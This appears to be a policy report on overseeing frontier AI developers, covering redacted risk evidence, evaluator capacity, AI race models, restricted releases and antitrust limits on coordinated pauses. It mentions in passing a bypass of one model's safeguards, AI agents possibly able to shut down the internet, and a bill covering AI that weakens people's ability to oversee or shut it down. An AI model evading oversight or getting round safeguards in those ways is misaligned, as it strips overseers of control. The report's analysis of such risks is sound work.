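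Anthropic made a far larger redaction in November 2026. METR had examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company, under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

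As with hidden chains of thought, the secrecy serves both safety and profit, because helping rivals to speed up may be dangerous and would also reduce Anthropic's lead. METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when other researchers would be most useful. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. A trusted evaluator's verdict is much better than nothing, but other scientists can't build on it as they could on the data.

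One way to judge a redaction is to ask who could use the missing information, and for what. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

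Learning that a speed-up might be 2.1 instead of 1.9 wouldn't help a rival build a better model, but the public would have learned that Anthropic was close to the threshold and unsure whether it had crossed it. Leaving that out looks more like an attempt to manage public perception than to protect a secret. It may also have been careless summarising, since people often cut caveats first when they shorten a document.

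Timing can also help show whether a developer is withholding a result for security or to avoid embarrassment. The security case for hiding a flaw in a safeguard weakens once the developer has fixed it, so a developer with that motive should be able to name a date or event after which it will publish. A developer avoiding embarrassment has no such point at which its reason expires. Readers can also compare companies. If one publishes a figure that another redacts, the second should explain why publishing it would be dangerous.

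None of these checks works on evidence that a developer never put in the report. Anthropic's February risk report left out some evidence without marking a redaction, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not examine whether the omissions were appropriate. SB 53's duty to justify redactions doesn't clearly cover such omissions. An evaluator can find them only if it can search the company's files itself, rather than just read the documents the company selects.

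## Is AI easier to oversee when fewer companies build it?

Searching a company's files takes skilled people, and each additional developer is another company for them to search. A smaller industry might therefore be easier to oversee. Evaluators would have fewer models to examine, and developers with fewer rivals could more easily wait for the results. The opposing view is that a few big companies will get regulators to do what they want, that a failure at one of them will affect everybody, and that officials will have no other companies to compare them with.

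### Counting developers and evaluators

The number of frontier developers depends on how close to the frontier a company must be to count. According to Just Security, the Frontier Model Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adding Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, France's Mistral and five Chinese developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) gives a generous count of 13. Counting only the leading companies would probably leave three or four.

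The three main public bodies that examine these companies' models are small.

| Body | Staff | Annual funding |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140, including 71 in its two main supervisory units | Not given |
| AISI | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million |
| CAISI | "Small" teams, no total given | $10 million |

The EU total comes from Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, and the figure of 71 from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to those two units in 2027, which would bring them to about 111. A report by Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. AISI's figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's website.

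CAISI has the most serious problems. The Trump administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for at most 28 and leave nothing for computing. Including a government loan, IFP puts CAISI's funding closer to $15 million, and it thinks CAISI needs $84 million to do everything the administration has asked.

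Suppose a testing body has 90 evaluators who each work 45 weeks a year, and each review takes 36 person-weeks. The body has 4,050 person-weeks a year, enough for about 112 reviews. If every developer has six releases a year to review, the body can cover at most 18 developers. Five developers would need only 30 reviews, but 40 would need 240, and the evaluators could do less than half of them.

At 36 person-weeks per review, the 90 evaluators could complete 112 reviews a year, more than the 78 needed for the 13 developers above. But 36 person-weeks may be far too few. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of AISI's 2025 review, the institute tested more than 30 frontier systems in two years. AISI also does other research, so this figure doesn't show how much work one test takes, but it is far below 112 reviews a year. If a review took 150 person-weeks, the 90 evaluators could complete only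 27 a year, too few even for five developers, so the depth of each review can matter as much as the number of companies.

The US review scheme also limits early access to 30 days. In four weeks, 90 evaluators can put in 360 person-weeks, enough for ten reviews. Forty developers would release 20 models in an average month and more in a busy one, so even in an average month there would be twice as many models as the evaluators could review.

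On the other hand, the work of evaluating models doesn't grow in strict proportion to their number. IFP notes that evaluators can use a test for years before it needs a major update. But they still have to find the set-up in which each model performs best and read hundreds of pages of its reasoning.

The shortage is mostly of money and staff. Reviewing all 240 models at 36 person-weeks each would take 192 evaluators, 102 more than the body has. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 each, the additional evaluators would cost about $36 million a year. It would be odd to give up competition in a whole industry to save that amount. Hiring the evaluators is harder than paying for them, though. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000, and that many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages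 at AI companies.

### Pressure to release early

Even a well-staffed evaluator can't do much if developers won't wait for its findings. Just Security argues that companies fear losing ground, and that the resulting pressure to release more capable models leaves them less time to build safeguards and assess risks. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition calling for an international way to slow development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, they say that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone.

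These people know their companies well, and their testimony is good evidence that the pressure exists. But it doesn't show how much safety work companies have cut because of the pressure, or that a tenth developer makes it worse, since two fierce rivals might be enough to create it.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes when extra rivals make an AI race more dangerous. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

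A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, which the paper calls enmity, runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much the race depends on skill. When it is small, a team can easily make up for a lack of skill by cutting corners.

In the first case, teams don't know anybody's capability, including their own. If one team lowers s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, so it gains εse/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams keep lowering s until the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at s = 1 if that formula gives more than 1.

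With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of s = 0.5 and five teams each choose s = 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Each team is less likely to win a crowded race, so it is also less likely to suffer for its own recklessness. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to 60% with five teams and to zero with two.

Knowledge changes the result. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones cut corners and the strong ones don't need to. If every team knows every capability, the strongest always wins, and it needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to 1, so a narrow lead makes it reckless. These are the chances of disaster from the paper's formulas with e = 1:

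| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

The danger is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's progress, including their own. Adding teams usually raises the danger, but when skill matters most and each team knows only its own progress, going from two teams to five lowers it from 1.3% to 0.5% in the table. In that case, only a weak team takes risks, and it is unlikely to beat four others. When progress is public, five teams are likely to be closer together than two, so the leader has less room for caution.

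Frontier developers publish test scores and can try each other's products, so the bottom row is probably the nearest to reality. If so, the comparisons published by AISI and CAISI have the drawback of helping developers see how close their rivals are. The model contains no regulator who could use the same information to stop a dangerous release, so this isn't a good argument for secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

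The percentages are not reliable forecasts because the model simplifies the market. In the model, companies run a single race, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Real companies release AI systems year after year, and the fifth-best developer can also release a dangerous one, so a crowded field is riskier than the model implies. The model also leaves out customers and courts, which can punish a careless company long before any catastrophe.

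Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview fits the idea that a company with a lead is freer to be cautious. Anthropic restricted the model in April 2026, and in June it still expected many other companies to need 6 to 12 months to build something similar. OpenAI needed less time, presenting GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. It limited the release because the US government asked. But the two companies may have judged the danger differently, and two releases are too few to show whether the idea is right.

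### The same dispute in banking

Economists have debated for decades whether competition makes banks take more risks. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) argued that it does, because competition reduces the future profits a bank would lose by failing.

Suppose a gamble has an 80% chance of earning a bank $20 million and a 20% chance of ruining it. If the bank's future profits are worth $200 million, the gamble's expected value is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 200 = −$24 million, and the bank refuses. If competition has cut those profits to $50 million, the expected value is +$6 million, and the bank accepts. Deposit insurance makes this worse, because insured depositors have little reason to avoid a reckless bank. Keeley found that large US banking companies with more market power held more capital and paid less for uninsured deposits, which suggests investors thought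 them safer.

Boyd and De Nicoló (2005) replied in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* that Keeley's side had overlooked the borrowers. A bank with little competition charges higher interest, which pushes borrowers into riskier projects. Suppose a business borrows $100 and loses nothing of its own if it fails. It can choose a safe project that returns $110 or a risky one that returns $114 half the time and nothing otherwise. At 5% interest, the safe project leaves the business $5, while the risky one leaves $4.50 on average. At 9%, the safe project leaves $1 and the risky one $2.50 on average. The higher rate makes the risky project more profitable for the business, and the bank then loses its money half the time.

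Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) showed in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* that competition makes loans cheaper, which makes borrowers safer but also shrinks the income that covers a bank's losses. In their model, the risk of failure can fall as the first new banks enter and rise as more follow.

Keeley's argument applies fairly well to AI. A developer that expects large profits has a reason to avoid a disaster that would destroy them, and the public would bear much of the loss from a catastrophe, as a deposit insurer does when a bank fails. Boyd and De Nicoló's argument applies more loosely. If a few companies make safeguarded models expensive or hard to get, some customers will run cheaper ones with weaker safeguards. Banking economists had decades of data on failures and balance sheets and still disagreed. AI has a handful of firms and a few years of data, so confident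 claims in either direction are premature.

### What overseers lose when there are few firms

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can protect them from competitors. A few large firms can organise more easily than hundreds of small ones, and each gains more from a favourable rule. However, capture can also happen in an industry of many small firms, since they can lobby through a trade association.

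AI testers depend on the developers they test. AISI has no regulatory power, according to The New York Times, and developers don't tell it how they train their top models. CAISI tests US companies' models under voluntary agreements. If there are only four frontier developers and one withdraws, testers lose access to a quarter of them, so they have reason to stay on good terms with all four. Testers and developers also recruit from the same labour market. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead a governance team at OpenAI. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic but sold the stake after joining.

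These ties create opportunities for capture but do not prove that it has happened. AISI reports finding major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which a captured body would be unlikely to do. The US government has also acted against Anthropic over the company's objections.

Political control may be the greater danger to CAISI, and breaking up the large developers would not protect its findings from the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of CAISI's senior officials would move to the White House. Critics told ABC News that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the industry. Others thought the White House could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

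The worry about single points of failure is better supported. In June 2026 a government order led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models for every customer on the same day. Customers could still turn to OpenAI, Google or an open-weight model. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, they would have had only its weaker models. Having several suppliers helps less when they share a weakness, such as reliance on the same cloud provider or a jailbreak that works on all their models.

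Having several developers also lets overseers compare them. If one developer says that nobody can block a certain attack at a reasonable cost, a regulator can check whether another already does. Anthropic made a comparison of its own in June, when it argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what had alarmed the government. But AISI found gaps in every model, which suggests that even the best developer may not be safe enough.

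An overseer can get most of the benefit of comparing AI companies with only four or five serious developers. Adding a second body of evaluators would then do more for safety than adding a sixth developer.

### Licences and fixed costs

Safety rules can reduce the number of developers. A licence would usually require tests, documents, security measures and lawyers, and much of that costs about the same whatever the company's size. If these costs came to $10 million a year, they would take 0.05% of a large company's $20 billion revenue but half of a start-up's $20 million, so the large company might even welcome the rule.

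Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California does with its revenue threshold. This protects competition, but revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a start-up that cheaply copies a frontier model may have a very capable model and almost no revenue. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover that start-up, and public funding for its tests would keep the cost from driving it out of the market. The US has no general licence for frontier models, so how much such costs would reduce competition there is still a guess.

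### Who got Mythos Preview?

The limited releases of 2026 offer more evidence than licensing does. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* named eleven outside launch partners for Mythos Preview, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, JPMorganChase, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, mostly to these participants.

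Anthropic chose which organisations got access to Mythos, though the government had influence. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials opposed a plan to bring the total number of recipients to about 120, citing security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that computing was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). A month later, after working with the government and others, Anthropic announced access for about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries.

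Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose its partners because a successful attack on any partner's software could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, but it favours organisations that are already large. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and a start-up competing with them would struggle to qualify, however good its engineers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which build their own models, got to study a competitor's best model.

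The excluded organisations lost time, because they had to use weaker tools while Anthropic's partners were finding thousands of serious flaws. IFP notes that the US agency that defends critical infrastructure still lacked access weeks after the release. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will need the most advanced tools, but its programme had reached about 200.

There is little evidence on whether any firm lost sales or customers. *Model Panic*, from R Street, a think tank that opposes such restrictions, argues that the restriction achieved little because the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same software with older open-weight models. If so, the excluded firms lost less than it seemed. But a flaw is easier to find once somebody has announced that the software contains one.

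### GPT-5.6 and its approved partners

The government took a more direct part in the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI described the group more cautiously, as trusted partners whose participation it had shared with the government. The public can't tell from this whether officials chose the partners, vetoed some or only read the list.

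OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* objected that such a process keeps the best tools from users, developers and defenders, and said it should not become the long-term default. The published prices suggest what the delay cost. Participants paid $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, while GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30. OpenAI says Sol was competitive on ExploitBench with about a third of the output tokens, so work that cost $125 in output on Mythos Preview would cost about $10 on Sol. Competition had cut the price of that work to about a twelfth in under three months, but most defenders had to wait for the lower price.

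The limit also covered two lesser models in the series. One of them, Terra, performed about as well as the older GPT-5.5 at half the price. A company spending $100,000 a month on GPT-5.5 would have missed about $50,000 in savings for every month it had to wait for Terra. OpenAI hoped to release the series widely within weeks, so the loss was probably small for most customers. The delay might have mattered more to a start-up whose rival was on the list.

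### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Officials lifted the controls 18 days later.

Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the method had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier models.

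Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government never published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether the order made anyone safer. Its effect on competition is clearer, because it stopped one company from selling its best products while its rivals kept selling theirs. An equally strict published standard that applied to all developers would have distorted the market less.

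R Street argues that the shutdown boosted Chinese developers, citing Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 within days at about a fifth of the price of leading American models. The timing was good for Z.ai, but R Street gives no sales figures, and a cheap, capable model would have attracted customers even without the shutdown.

### Models kept inside the company

A developer can also keep its strongest model to itself. This removes the risk of public misuse and makes distillation much harder, while the developer still benefits from using the model internally. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code. If a model nearly doubles the speed of research, as METR's figure of 1.97 for Anthropic suggests, a company using it does almost a year's work in six months. Competitors can't buy access to the model, so those without an equally good one fall behind.

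Partial release has a similar effect. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records that an earlier update, Mythos 5.1, was still limited to a small set of vetted organisations. Overseers may see less of a model that never leaves the company. The US review gives officials access before the date trusted partners get a model, and a purely internal model has no such date. California's summaries of the risks from such models go to state officials, not the public. Rules that apply when a company starts using a powerful model, rather than when it sells one, would close this gap without forcing a release.

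### Has competition policy produced more developers?

There is no good evidence that competition policy has increased the number of frontier developers. Britain's competition authority examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and by March 2025 it had closed all three inquiries without ordering changes. Inquiries like these can keep the number of developers from falling by stopping a large company from absorbing a smaller one, but they don't give anyone the chips or engineers to start a new one.

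Most of the new credible rivals are from China, where companies have used open weights to win customers and, according to their American competitors, distillation to catch up. American competition policy had little to do with either. It may have deterred some mergers, but these would be almost impossible to count because they were never proposed.

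## May competing developers agree to slow down or share safety information?

Competition law has done little to increase the number of AI developers, but it does limit what existing developers may agree with each other. In the United States, rivals can warn each other about a dangerous flaw with fairly little legal risk, but they may be breaking the law if they agree to stop training stronger models, even if they all fear a catastrophe.

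### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". It covers only agreements, so a company that decides by itself to delay a model does not violate it, even if the delay harms its customers.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits case by case. They treat a few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se (in themselves) and condemn them without considering the reasons for them.

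Suppose three bakeries share a method for detecting contaminated flour. A court would weigh the effects and probably find that customers get safer bread while the bakeries still compete. If the bakeries instead agree to bake 20% fewer loaves each, the court would not consider the argument that people eat too much bread.

A coordinated pause in AI development looks more like the second agreement, because competitors promise not to develop or release products. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could therefore hold it illegal per se. A court might instead apply the rule of reason, as the Supreme Court did in a 1984 case about an output limit on televised college football, because sports teams must agree on some things to have a league at all. But AI developers can build models without agreeing on anything, so the football case helps them only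 a little.

Even under the rule of reason, safety is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so the engineers could not argue that it was bad for their industry. A safety measure can still count in a company's favour if it improves products and so helps them compete. A pause is harder to defend because the case for it is that competition itself has become too dangerous.

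Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI developers because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not their customers. A company would be taking a legal risk by relying on that leniency.

The EU's Article 101 also forbids agreements that restrict competition and treats some, including limits on production, as harmful by their nature. But companies can defend an agreement by proving that it brings improvements, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves some competition in place. In 1999 the European Commission accepted such a defence from washing-machine makers that had agreed to stop making and importing their least energy-efficient models. An agreement among AI developers to slow down would differ because it would hold back their best products rather than their worst.

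### Four arrangements, from safest to riskiest

Sharing information about threats is usually lawful. Suppose Anthropic bans a reseller for distillation and sends OpenAI the reseller's network addresses and the pattern of its requests. OpenAI can then ban the same reseller without harming honest customers. The exchange becomes legally risky if the two teams also discuss matters such as prices or the release date of the next model. Each company should also decide separately whether to ban the reseller, because a joint ban can look like a boycott.

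Developers that each decide independently to pause also face fairly little antitrust risk, because they have made no agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself prove a conspiracy. The companies' public statements can create risk, though. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, took action against the advertising company Valassis because its chief executive had used a call with investors to invite a rival to end a price war. The FTC did not need to show that the rival had accepted.

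The third arrangement uses a common auditor. Felstead describes a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. A developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. In one version, each developer signs a separate contract with the auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses.

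The separate contracts help, but a court could still find an agreement among the developers if each signed because it knew the others would. One company's failed test would also stop another company's work. The arrangement would be easier to defend if the auditor could pause only the model that failed, but then a rival could keep building a similar one.

A binding pause, in which developers promise each other to stop, is the riskiest of the four. If a court treated it as a plain limit on output, the developers would have no chance to justify it. The Justice Department can prosecute such agreements as crimes, and customers can sue for three times what they lost.

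Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a six-month pause makes each subscription worth $2 a month less than it would have been. Their loss would be $120 million, which tripled gives damages of $360 million. The plaintiffs could collect the whole amount from any one of the companies. These figures are invented, but with liability on that scale, a company lawyer might refuse to approve a pause even if the chance of losing in court is modest.

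### Why a credible pause is easy to prove in court

Each developer would gain by secretly continuing while the others stopped. An effective pause therefore needs rules, inspections and penalties, each of which is also evidence of an agreement.

| Feature | Why the pause needs it | What a plaintiff could use it to show |
|---|---|---|
| A written promise to stop | Nobody wants to be the only one to stop | The companies made an agreement |
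| A defined trigger and end | Everyone must know when to stop and restart | The agreement limited output |
| Notice of failed tests | Others must know which models are similar | Rivals exchanged details of unreleased products |
| Inspection of computing use | A developer could train a model in secret | Rivals monitored each other's output |
| A penalty for cheating | Promises alone may not hold | The companies were not free to compete |

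Suppose a developer could make $500 million by cheating and would keep the money even if caught. If inspectors catch 80% of cheats, the penalty must exceed $625 million to make cheating unprofitable, because 80% of $625 million is $500 million. A clause imposing a penalty that large would make the pause much more reliable, but it would also be close to the strongest evidence an antitrust plaintiff could have.

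Price-fixing cartels face the same difficulty, since each member can gain by undercutting the others. Courts are therefore suspicious when competitors monitor and punish one another. The developers could reduce their legal risk by dropping the inspections and penalties, but then each could only hope that the others stop. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused.

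### Does the law really deter cooperation?

Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust law had made the Forum's members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", according to Just Security. CNAS has listed information that members could usefully share, including suspicious account details, network origins and hashed prompts. Hashing scrambles a prompt so that two companies can check whether they received the same text without showing it to each other.

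The Justice Department and the FTC added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000. The guidelines did not mention AI, but they showed lawyers how the agencies would assess a joint project. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into what should replace the guidelines. Several organisations asked the agencies to cover AI safety, and the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, asked them to presume that genuine AI research collaborations help competition if they are reasonably limited to work such as research and testing.

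Companies can ask the agencies for an opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months. A 1993 law gives some protection to joint research ventures that notify the government, but it suits formal contracts better than urgent calls between researchers at different companies about a dangerous flaw.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that want more freedom to cooperate, or from people who want to give it to them. Meserole speaks for the developers. The employees who blame company lawyers do so off the record. Just Security's article comes from people at the Law Reform Institute who drafted a forerunner of the bill now before Congress. A company might also blame antitrust law when it doesn't want to help a competitor. Just Security accepts that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may play a part.

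Some independent evidence supports this. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that lawyers' antitrust warnings had made some companies hesitate to share information about cyber threats. Enforcers have not reassured AI companies. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then running the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be an AI giant but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

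The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, however, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection. The Forum's members already share some safety information. Meserole's testimony is better evidence of company lawyers' fears than of what a court would forbid. The law therefore probably deters some useful cooperation, particularly quick and informal contact, but nobody has measured how much.

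### From a proposal to a lawsuit

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on AI systems that could design their own successors. The institute wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It also warned that everyone could end up less safe if a slowdown let the least cautious developers catch up. Employees of leading AI companies made a related argument in their petition for an international slowdown.

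Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay on 12 September urging the whole industry to slow down. He feared that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet within as little as six months. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he acknowledged the legal problem and suggested that the government could mediate talks between developers, or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

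OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Two days later Altman said OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Also on 15 September, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, gave the first public sign of how the Trump administration viewed Amodei's request. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic. He said that when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought the regulations would keep new competitors out, and that also exempting the established companies should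 make everyone "deeply suspicious".

This is a reasonable worry about any industry that asks for both. But it doesn't show that the companies are insincere, and it applies less to Altman, who welcomed federal safety rules but said OpenAI could start without an exemption.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. Their complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* alleges that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduced the value of the subscriptions. They seek treble damages and an order against the agreement.

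According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint relies on press reports and the executives' public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs allege that Amodei's essay was the offer and his rivals' replies were the acceptance. They also argue that the companies showed they knew the risk by asking for a waiver, and showed intent by going ahead without one. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

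If courts accepted the argument about the waiver, companies would have a reason to stop asking whether their plans are legal. That would be bad for both safety and competition, because an open request gives officials and the public a chance to object.

The plaintiffs' weakest point is probably proving that there was an agreement. Several executives can think the industry should slow down without promising each other to do it. Antitrust law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to that. Lehane's remark may help them more than Amodei's essay, because it describes competitors working together. But it would be much weaker evidence if the companies spent those weeks comparing safety tests rather than agreeing on release dates.

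To win damages, the plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something. OpenAI was publishing results for a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November, so it had not stopped developing models. The plaintiffs could argue that the model would have been better or arrived sooner without the agreement, but that would be hard to prove.

The court appears not to have ruled in the case by early December 2026. Company lawyers have already learned from it that they have to worry about customers as well as the government.

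### The White House's answer

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. On 29 September AI leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, which Trump called "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). A moral commitment gives the public little protection if a company changes its mind, and it may give the companies little protection too. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' informal approval does not make an unlawful agreement lawful, so if competitors used such an accord to limit the pace of development, signing it at the White House would not give them immunity.

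The administration's position on an exemption hardened in October. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. "Moat-digging" means protecting a business from competitors, so the administration's criticism is close to Ferguson's. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption, though its actual scope would depend on the wording.

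### The Schiff and Banks bill

Congress already had a detailed proposal before Amodei wrote his essay. In June, Representative Bob Latta offered similar wording as an amendment to a larger House bill. On 23 July, a Republican and a Democrat in each chamber introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act: Latta and George Whitesides in the House, and Jim Banks and Adam Schiff in the Senate. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill at one point in the negotiations.

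The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six kinds of risk:

- theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, where this poses a significant threat to national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or loss of control over it
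- AI that substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, contain or shut it down
- AI that improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms
- weak protection against unauthorised access, where this could lead to one of these harms or would benefit one of the four countries

The bill would let companies exchange information and assistance about these risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI, if they first send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. The bill could therefore cover all four arrangements, including a binding pause.

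To get this protection, a company would have to prove in court that it had probably acted in good faith and that its exclusive purpose was to reduce a covered risk. Under the bill, a purpose is "exclusive" if at most an insubstantial part of the action serves other purposes. A company that received information would also need internal controls to limit other uses of it.

This burden of proof would discourage abuse, but it would also leave companies with some of the uncertainty they face now. Suppose a developer joins a six-month pause while its next model is running late. The pause helps its business whatever its reason for joining, and a plaintiff would say so. The exemption would give the company a defence in the lawsuit but would not prevent it from being sued.

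The protection for delays is looser in other ways. The companies must notify the Justice Department but don't need its approval, so they could stop work the day after giving notice. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The department could ask a court to stop a delay if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the delay was likely to increase the covered risks overall. A delay that let a more reckless developer take the lead might meet that second test.

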